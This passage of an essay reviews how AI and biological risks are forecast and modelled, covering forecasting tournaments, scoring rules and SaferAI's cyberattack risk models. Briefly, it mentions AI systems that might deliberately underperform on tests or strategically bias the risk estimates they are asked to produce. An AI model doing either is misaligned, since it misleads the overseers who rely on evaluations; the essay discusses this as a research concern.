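The format may also have made persuasion difficult. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and said he waited more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such a complex subject. According to other commenters, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts'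 median is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. It may also depend on how the institute asked the question, since the public's answers were far lower when the format changed from percentages to "1 in X".

### How the first forecasts turned out

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability the groups gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

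| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For a planner who had trusted the two groups equally beforehand, the Olympiad result alone would favour the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost 4 to 1. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models led to all four, so their combined weight is much closer to that of one surprising result.

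Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on each of these AI and climate questions, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

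Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. A forecast of no change is still a poor guide to existential risk, because it would be right every year until the catastrophe. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual forecaster by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend formula.

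FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates, though it had hoped to use the former to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk by 2100 than the least accurate quarter. Planners therefore can't yet choose between 0.38% and 3% by weighting forecasters by their accuracy. FRI could have missed a modest relationship, because it had 38 outcomes to score and the differences in skill were small.

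The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions cover employment in rich countries, the cost of hydrogen and the use of nuclear weapons.

### A continuing panel on AI

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, FRI asked the panel to predict the best score any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters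 Think About the Future of AI Research*.

A reader pointed out that this score, which seemed to show five years of progress in a few weeks, came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four leading systems before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still badly wrong by the rule FRI had set, but that rule made the jump in ability look larger than it was.

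From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed experts and superforecasters about METR's "time horizon", here the length of tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The best system's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert also expects AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

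In 2022, superforecasters were more cautious than experts in forecasting AI progress, but here they expected faster progress than the experts. Their views had also changed more over the previous nine months. FRI had twice asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. This is some evidence that superforecasters respond to results, although the panel has different experts from the tournament.

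Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. In 2025, many expected scores on another programming test, SWE-bench Verified, to climb from 72% to around 90%, because companies were training their systems to do well on it. Scores stopped at around 80%, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls slightly puzzling. A planner who adjusted every AI forecast upward would have made this one less accurate.

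LEAP's most important questions remain open. The median expert gives an 80% chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) sets a demanding standard for this. AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Questions like this are partly forecasts of the panel's future opinion, which makes them easy to misreport. Comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describe how FRI revised its launch report after readers found an error in how it had framed another question of this type.

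### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Forecasts of AI test scores are of little use for predicting harm unless someone also estimates how much harm a given ability would cause. FRI tried to connect the two by asking 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, and 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

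Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A planner who took the answers literally would then have had to multiply their estimate of the risk by five.

A later study casts doubt on that step. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, FRI asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the results in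 *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the worst predictions, though the samples were too small to draw strong conclusions from the differences between groups. The trial was also small. Its success rates correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. That range excludes the median forecast of 27%, but AI may still have helped, and newer models might help more.

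AI reached a level on a written test years before most participants in the first study expected, but it gave novices less practical help than participants in the second study expected. Answering laboratory questions well evidently doesn't translate directly into success at lab work, which is a reason to distrust the jump from 0.3% to 1.5%. Participants in the second study seem not to have made that jump. Before they saw the trial results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3%, although AI had already met the condition that was supposed to raise it to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because they were mostly different people and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak.

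After the results, the median risk estimate among the 65 people who answered again fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it. The median estimate for that case was 0.7%.

We can't yet say which of these figures is most accurate. Ten years without an outbreak would barely help us choose between them, because the chance of such a decade is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

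### Why scoring barely tests the tail

Tournaments use proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is one. If an event's true probability is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected Brier penalty is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the penalty for being wrong, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. It depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so it is always small when both are very small. The second term comes from chance, and nobody can avoid it.

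The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Forecast | True probability | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

The Brier score penalizes forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% about 100 times as heavily as forecasting 1% when it is 0.01%. Yet for a disaster that would kill 8 billion people, the second error raises the estimate of expected deaths from 800,000 to 80 million. The logarithmic score handles small probabilities better, but it penalizes calling a 1% risk 0.01% about four times as heavily as the reverse, and its penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite.

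In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how poorly forecasting scores detect overestimates of small risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. To be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better, the organisers would need roughly 100 million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

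Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Organisers could reduce the number further by asking only about rare events. A forecaster who gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance expects about three to happen. If the true chance is 0.01%, probably none will, which would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high.

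Overestimates of small risks are therefore detectable in principle, but nobody can write 300 independent questions about human extinction.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

For questions about years after 2030, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions whose answers will come too late or never. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

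The hope is that everyone will look for the truth because they expect the others to do so. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. All three answers are stable, because once everyone has chosen one, nobody gains by changing. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect it to lead everyone to the same number, their best strategy is to do it too.

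Private knowledge creates another difficulty. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

When Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known answers, people randomly assigned to it were as accurate as people scored on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a group with no incentive. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but much weaker evidence about how well it works on questions where trying harder doesn't help because nobody has the relevant facts.

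In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. According to Hadshar, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% among all AI experts. If people who understand others' views also understand the world better, these lower figures deserve more weight.

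Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Many superforecasters know one another and have discussed forecasts for years, so their higher scores may reflect knowing what their friends would say rather than better judgment.

Reciprocal scoring also gives no credit for being right when everyone else is wrong. Before the Castle Bravo test, a physicist who suspected that lithium-7 would add to the explosion could have won a prize under this scoring by predicting that her colleagues would say 4 to 8 megatons. The tournament also asked people for their own forecasts, so a dissenter could record her view, but for the years after 2030 her score depended on how well she predicted other people's forecasts.

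### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

A few long-range forecasts are old enough to score directly. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these questions resolved in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

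Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. Long-range forecasting may therefore be feasible in some fields, and a short-range advantage for specialists may help identify them. In the 2022 tournament, however, experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall.

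The study also shows how much a judgment of forecasters' skill can depend on one event. The specialists' lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. A forecaster who underestimated the risk of nuclear war may therefore look skilled only because the war didn't happen.

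Two errors can also cancel out. Someone who overestimates the probability for the first five years, but raises it too little for longer periods, may still give roughly the right probability for 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. They gave forecasters a fair chance by choosing variables that changed slowly, had known causes, and had a 5% to 25% rate of change over 25 years. A disaster caused by advanced AI might have none of these features, so even a strong result would have been weak evidence that people can forecast one.

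### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate. One is to count similar past events, but they see none that bear on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but the risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, for which there is no comparable theory. The third is personal judgement, which they would accept from someone with a proven record, but nobody can have a proven record of forecasting human extinction.

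They regard the 2022 tournament as the best exercise of its kind but still find its results unusable. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The written reasons contained few quantitative models and much ordinary speculation. They argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that a guess is not a good enough reason for a policy such as banning the open release of AI models, which would harm people who benefit from them.

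They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They think the logarithmic score also raises estimates, because it penalizes underestimates so heavily that an unsure forecaster does best to choose an estimate toward the top of her range.

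A proper scoring rule doesn't bias risk estimates in a way that should worry a planner who wants to know the expected number of deaths. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%, the rule rewards her for reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected deaths.

The record since 2022 has also undermined Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer the superforecasters'. They gave this advice because experts had done worse in past research, but in the tournament's first results superforecasters were no more accurate than experts, and they were further from the truth on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones are more useful for policy. Those forecasts have not been especially reliable so far either, though people can check them.

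A reader replied to the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either, and that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit freedom, and for that reason they don't examine how forecasts might be too low. This principle is reasonable for a burdensome and permanent ban, but less persuasive for precautions that impose little burden, or when waiting for proof could lead to many deaths.

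Governments still have to divide their money among threats, but the tournament can't support a precise budget. In the economist Jones's model, the 3% risk estimated by the tournament's AI experts would justify heavy spending, while the 0.088% estimated by the top fifth of its superforecasters would justify none. The tournament's results so far give little reason to choose one estimate over the other.

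Another reader pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it, a problem that better forecasters wouldn't solve. If astronomers were sure of deflecting any dangerous asteroid, the risk of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, a superforecaster may give a low probability of an AI catastrophe because she expects strong safeguards.

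Organisers can get round this by asking for the risk with and without a particular measure. In FRI's first biological-risk study, participants assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert then put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25%. With protections against people tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, the figure fell to 0.4%. Those two numbers are more useful to a minister than a single estimate of catastrophic risk because they show roughly what the safeguards would achieve. That depends on the experts being right, and the same experts had misjudged by years when AI would pass a virology test.

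## Risk models that combine causal steps with expert estimates

When experts estimate a risk with and without a safeguard, their answers show how much they expect the safeguard to help, but not why. Analysts can learn more by splitting a disaster into steps, estimating how likely each step is and calculating the total risk. Engineers developed this approach in the nuclear and aerospace industries. Too few reactors have melted down to give a reliable meltdown rate, but valves and pumps fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates.

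### Fault trees and event trees

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts with a mishap and branches forward, depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree, like the one for the car that won't start, works backward from a failure to its causes.

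Suppose a reactor loses its cooling water once in 1,000 years. (The figures are invented.) Emergency cooling then fails 1% of the time, and when it does, radioactive material escapes 10% of the time. This branch of the event tree has a yearly probability of 0.1% × 1% × 10%, or one in a million.

The 1% comes from a fault tree. Emergency cooling fails if a valve sticks, which has a 0.5% chance, or if both power supplies fail, each of which has a 7% chance. Where a failure requires several faults at once, the tree has an AND gate and the analyst multiplies: 7% × 7% = 0.49%. Where any one fault is enough, it has an OR gate and the analyst calculates the chance that at least one occurs:

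1 − (1 − 0.5%) × (1 − 0.49%) ≈ 1%

Engineers can thus estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by testing valves and power supplies. But they must also list every important fault and know how the faults are related. If both power supplies are in the same basement and always fail together when it floods, the chance of losing both is 7%, and a release of radioactive material becomes more than seven times as likely.

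That list is much harder to write for AI, because people use general-purpose systems in open-ended settings and a system's errors may not be visible in its output. Touzet and colleagues compared five established sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For example, a regulator might require a plant to withstand a particular accident, however unlikely it is. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees because they don't fully understand how their systems work. AI regulators would therefore have to rely more on probabilities than nuclear regulators do, and they would have much weaker data for estimating them.

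### Legal duties to model AI risk

Lawmakers have begun to require risk assessments. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls on its signatories to model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, a term it doesn't define. In California, Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their assessments and safeguards. The bill largely leaves open how to estimate the probability of such harm.

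In practice, developers mostly set thresholds for what an AI system can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for cyberattacks that leading developers have published. Microsoft's "High" level, for example, depends on whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low to medium skill. Magic, a smaller developer, has a more measurable threshold, which includes a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker would have to spend on certain tasks. Even a threshold this precise doesn't show how many people would use the ability, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do.

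### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method in December 2025 for estimating these missing quantities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. choose scenarios
2. break each scenario into factors that people can estimate
3. estimate the harm without AI
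4. choose AI test scores that are relevant to each factor
5. ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise
6. combine the answers by simulation

Analysts describe each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. In the cyber domain this produced 560 combinations, so they kept a few that were realistic, common in past records and likely to change with AI.

For each scenario, the expected harm in a year is

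number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the following invented example, AI raises each factor by a modest amount.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 250 | 25% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| Average damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 20% |
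| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $54 million | 170% |

The expected harm nearly triples, even though no factor rises by more than half. A developer who looked only at the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

The chance of success usually depends on several steps, and the analyst has to decide how finely to divide them. Narrow questions are easier to answer and to match with a test. However, an expert who gives one overall estimate may allow for unusual routes that no list of steps includes. Experts who answer many narrow questions may also picture different attacks, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that an attacker could skip. Including an optional step with a 50% chance of success would wrongly halve the estimate.

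The estimates without AI come from incident reports, other past data and expert review. To check whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it only shows that he could spot deliberate errors. He would probably have accepted a figure that everyone in the field wrongly believes.

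The team then links each factor to a benchmark whose tasks it can rank by difficulty. Experts imagine an AI system that reliably solves tasks up to a certain level but usually fails at harder ones. They estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that system, then do the same for about four other levels. Analysts can fill in the values between these levels, so they only need a new AI system's test scores to update the estimate. But any fault in the scores, such as the effect of training toward the test, carries over into the estimated harm.

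### How the simulation handles uncertainty

The experts follow the IDEA protocol and give a range for every factor as well as a best guess. Analysts turn each range into a curve. For quantities such as damage, they use one whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert thinks the average damage per attack is most likely $500,000, and the fitted curve runs from $100,000 to $4.9 million. The curve's mean is about $1.2 million, so multiplying best guesses together would seriously understate the expected harm.

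The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of expected yearly harm. Drawing every factor from the same expert preserves the links between that expert's answers. If one expert expects AI to triple both the number of attackers and their success rate, and another expects no change, the average is a fivefold increase in harm. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give an average of only fourfold.

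This distribution can mislead a planner studying tail risk, because it shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* yearly harm, not how much the harm would vary from year to year. Consider a crime that costs $20 million every year and a disaster that costs $20 billion once in 1,000 years. Both have an expected yearly harm of $20 million. If the experts were certain of these figures, the simulation would give the same result for both, although only the disaster could bankrupt an insurer.

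Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when losses have a fat tail, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. To do so, an analyst could add a second simulation stage that draws the number of successful attacks in a year and the damage from each. That would give an exceedance probability, but the analyst would still need to know the shape of the tail.

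### Nine cyberattack scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI and outside specialists tested the method on nine scenarios. These range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that required 50 sets of estimates from each of them, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For the other scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented profiles of cybersecurity specialists and asking for estimates from each point of view. One human expert then looked through the results for implausible values.

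In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could reliably solve all the tasks in the two benchmarks. The estimated increases came mainly from more attacks in some scenarios, and from more damage or a better chance of success in others. They were not clearly related to the attackers' skill.

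The estimated harm fell in the scenarios for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues suspect that the method also contributed to the fall, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI. In the earlier damage example, the most likely value was $500,000 and the average about $1.2 million. If a simulated expert raised the most likely value to $600,000 but gave a range of $300,000 to $900,000, the average would fall to $600,000. That would halve the expected harm even though the most likely damage from an attack had risen.

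The team also ran the simulated experts on the scenario that the human experts had assessed. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely than the human experts did, perhaps only because one AI model played all five roles.

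The lower figures may still be right. Virologists and superforecasters both overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and the nine cybersecurity experts could have made the same mistake. Some of their answers were also odd. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability.

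Simulated experts might also share the blind spots of the systems under assessment. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues call this a problem of circularity and warn that more capable AI systems could strategically bias their estimates. Agreement with human experts on today's questions wouldn't rule this out.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. That seems right for comparisons within a scenario, but comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because differences in the width of the simulated experts' ranges could change how the scenarios rank.

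### When the steps depend on one another

Suppose a disaster requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If either all of them happen or none do, it is 50%. The estimates for the individual steps are the same in both cases, so checking them more carefully would not show which total is right.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Each step still has an average success rate of 50%, but the chance of completing all five is

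(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 30%

This is nearly ten times the answer for independent steps, because an attacker who completes one step is probably skilled and so likely to complete the next.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct total if experts estimate each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded. In this example, the correct estimates would be 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, whose product is about 30%. SaferAI asks its experts for conditional estimates like these. But an expert who forgets the condition and thinks of a typical attacker each time will answer 50% at every step and greatly underestimate the risk.

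Dependence has the opposite effect when an attacker needs only one of several routes to work. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. If the same defence blocks all three or none, the chance is 10%.

Analysts can represent a shared cause directly, for example by first sampling the attacker's skill level and then estimating every step for that level. SaferAI's models do something similar with AI ability, because the experts estimate each step for a given test score. But the models omit some links between the factors, such as the possibility that more people may attempt an attack once it is more likely to succeed.

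Adding all such links would quickly become impractical. Five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45, and each pair could need its own estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that these extra estimates can be too uncertain to be worth including.

If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on its test scores will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such a failure would influence the result more than any other factor in a model that included it. Their current models assume that the scores are accurate.

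### Bayesian networks and risk bands

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. SaferAI uses these networks to combine the steps of a scenario. Jackson and colleagues propose using them to judge whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold, and use AI-assisted phishing as an example. Their network can include both attackers' abilities and defences, and new evidence about one part changes the estimates for the others.

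Suppose a regulator will accept a yearly risk of up to 5% for some type of major incident. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system has a dangerous ability. They put the yearly risk at 10% if it does and 1% if it doesn't, so the overall risk is 2.8%. Analysts then have the system tested with a method that detects the ability 80% of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't.

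| Test result | Chance that the ability exists | Yearly risk of a major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 20% | 2.8% |
| Ability detected | 67% | 7% |
| Ability not detected | 5% | 1.5% |

A positive result takes the risk over the limit, and a regulator could state in advance that this would stop a release or trigger an audit. The decision also depends on the yearly risk with the ability. If that were 6% instead of 10%, a positive result would raise the total only to about 4.3%, which is within the limit.

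The tables in a Bayesian network can become very large. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, but one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts can't carefully estimate that many. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent attackers and defenders who respond to each other.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the nuclear industry's approach for AI in a form that requires less precision. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, assessors work through a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world and areas of possible impact. For each, they ask what harm could follow if the system is competent and if it is incompetent. They also trace possible harms back to their causes. This makes them less likely to consider only familiar attacks, though Murray and colleagues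 think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Assessors estimate the probability of harm by multiplying the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. They place the result in a broad band instead of giving an exact figure, which is more honest when experts can hardly tell 0.2% from 0.8%. But if a band runs from 0.1% to 1%, a safeguard that cuts a risk from 0.8% to 0.4% leaves it in the same band. Bands are therefore better for deciding which hazards to study than for comparing safeguards.

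### Missing scenarios, changing attackers and untested results

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop at which 22 experts discussed these methods. Their paper compares the methods and lists many weaknesses. This criticism is more credible because several of the paper's authors had helped develop the methods.

Analysts can model only a small fraction of the ways AI could cause harm, so participants thought that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on the total risk. SaferAI's models also count only the listed routes to harm within each scenario. A Bayesian network can include a "leak" probability for unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes have a combined chance of 2% and the unlisted ones 3%, such a model gives 2% when the true figure is about 5%. Experiments with fault trees for a car showed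 that even experienced people tend not to notice what a diagram omits.

This method cannot supply a scenario that nobody has imagined. It also has difficulty with attacks that people can imagine but have never happened. If no one has ever attempted an attack, the number of attackers without AI is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero, so experts must guess the number of attackers directly. Loss of control over AI cannot happen without AI, so the cyber study's comparison of risk with and without AI is unavailable. Murray and colleagues believe their method could also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but so far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

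Most of the models are also static, describing a likely attack against a fixed defence. But defenders repair weaknesses and attackers change tactics, sometimes during a single attack. Analysts could add these reactions, but this would require many more uncertain estimates. Workshop participants generally preferred to update the models after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack, though they doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

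The cyber study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to an AI system's abilities and that defenders don't improve their protection in response. These assumptions can make its estimates for individual scenarios too high. If they do, the sum of those estimates may not be a lower bound, even though many scenarios are missing.

Such questions are hard to settle in the usual way, by comparison with real outcomes, because the catastrophes these models are meant to prevent haven't happened and records of smaller incidents are poor. Victims often hide attacks, failed attempts go unrecorded, and reports seldom show whether AI made a difference. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also get harder to tell how much harm they would have done without it.

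Analysts can instead test how much the result changes when they change an uncertain input. If it hardly changes, an error in that input doesn't matter much. The test can show that a model is fragile, but it can't confirm that the model is right, because a model that omits the most dangerous route to catastrophe may still give very stable results. Adding detail doesn't help when the data are poor, and several participants thought it could create a false sense of accuracy.

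To declare an AI system safe enough, a regulator needs an upper bound on the risk, which an incomplete set of scenarios can't provide. Even if the modelled scenarios together fall below the permitted risk, the missing ones could push the total above it. The models are more useful as a warning, because a single well-supported scenario that exceeds the permitted risk gives the regulator a reason to act without knowing the total.

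### Comparing safeguards and choosing what to study

A model can rank safeguards correctly even if its estimate of total harm is wrong. When expected harm is a product of four factors, halving any one of them halves the total, whether the total is $20 million or $200 million. A planner who doesn't know how many attackers there are can therefore still compare a measure that would halve successful attacks with one that would cut attempts by a tenth.

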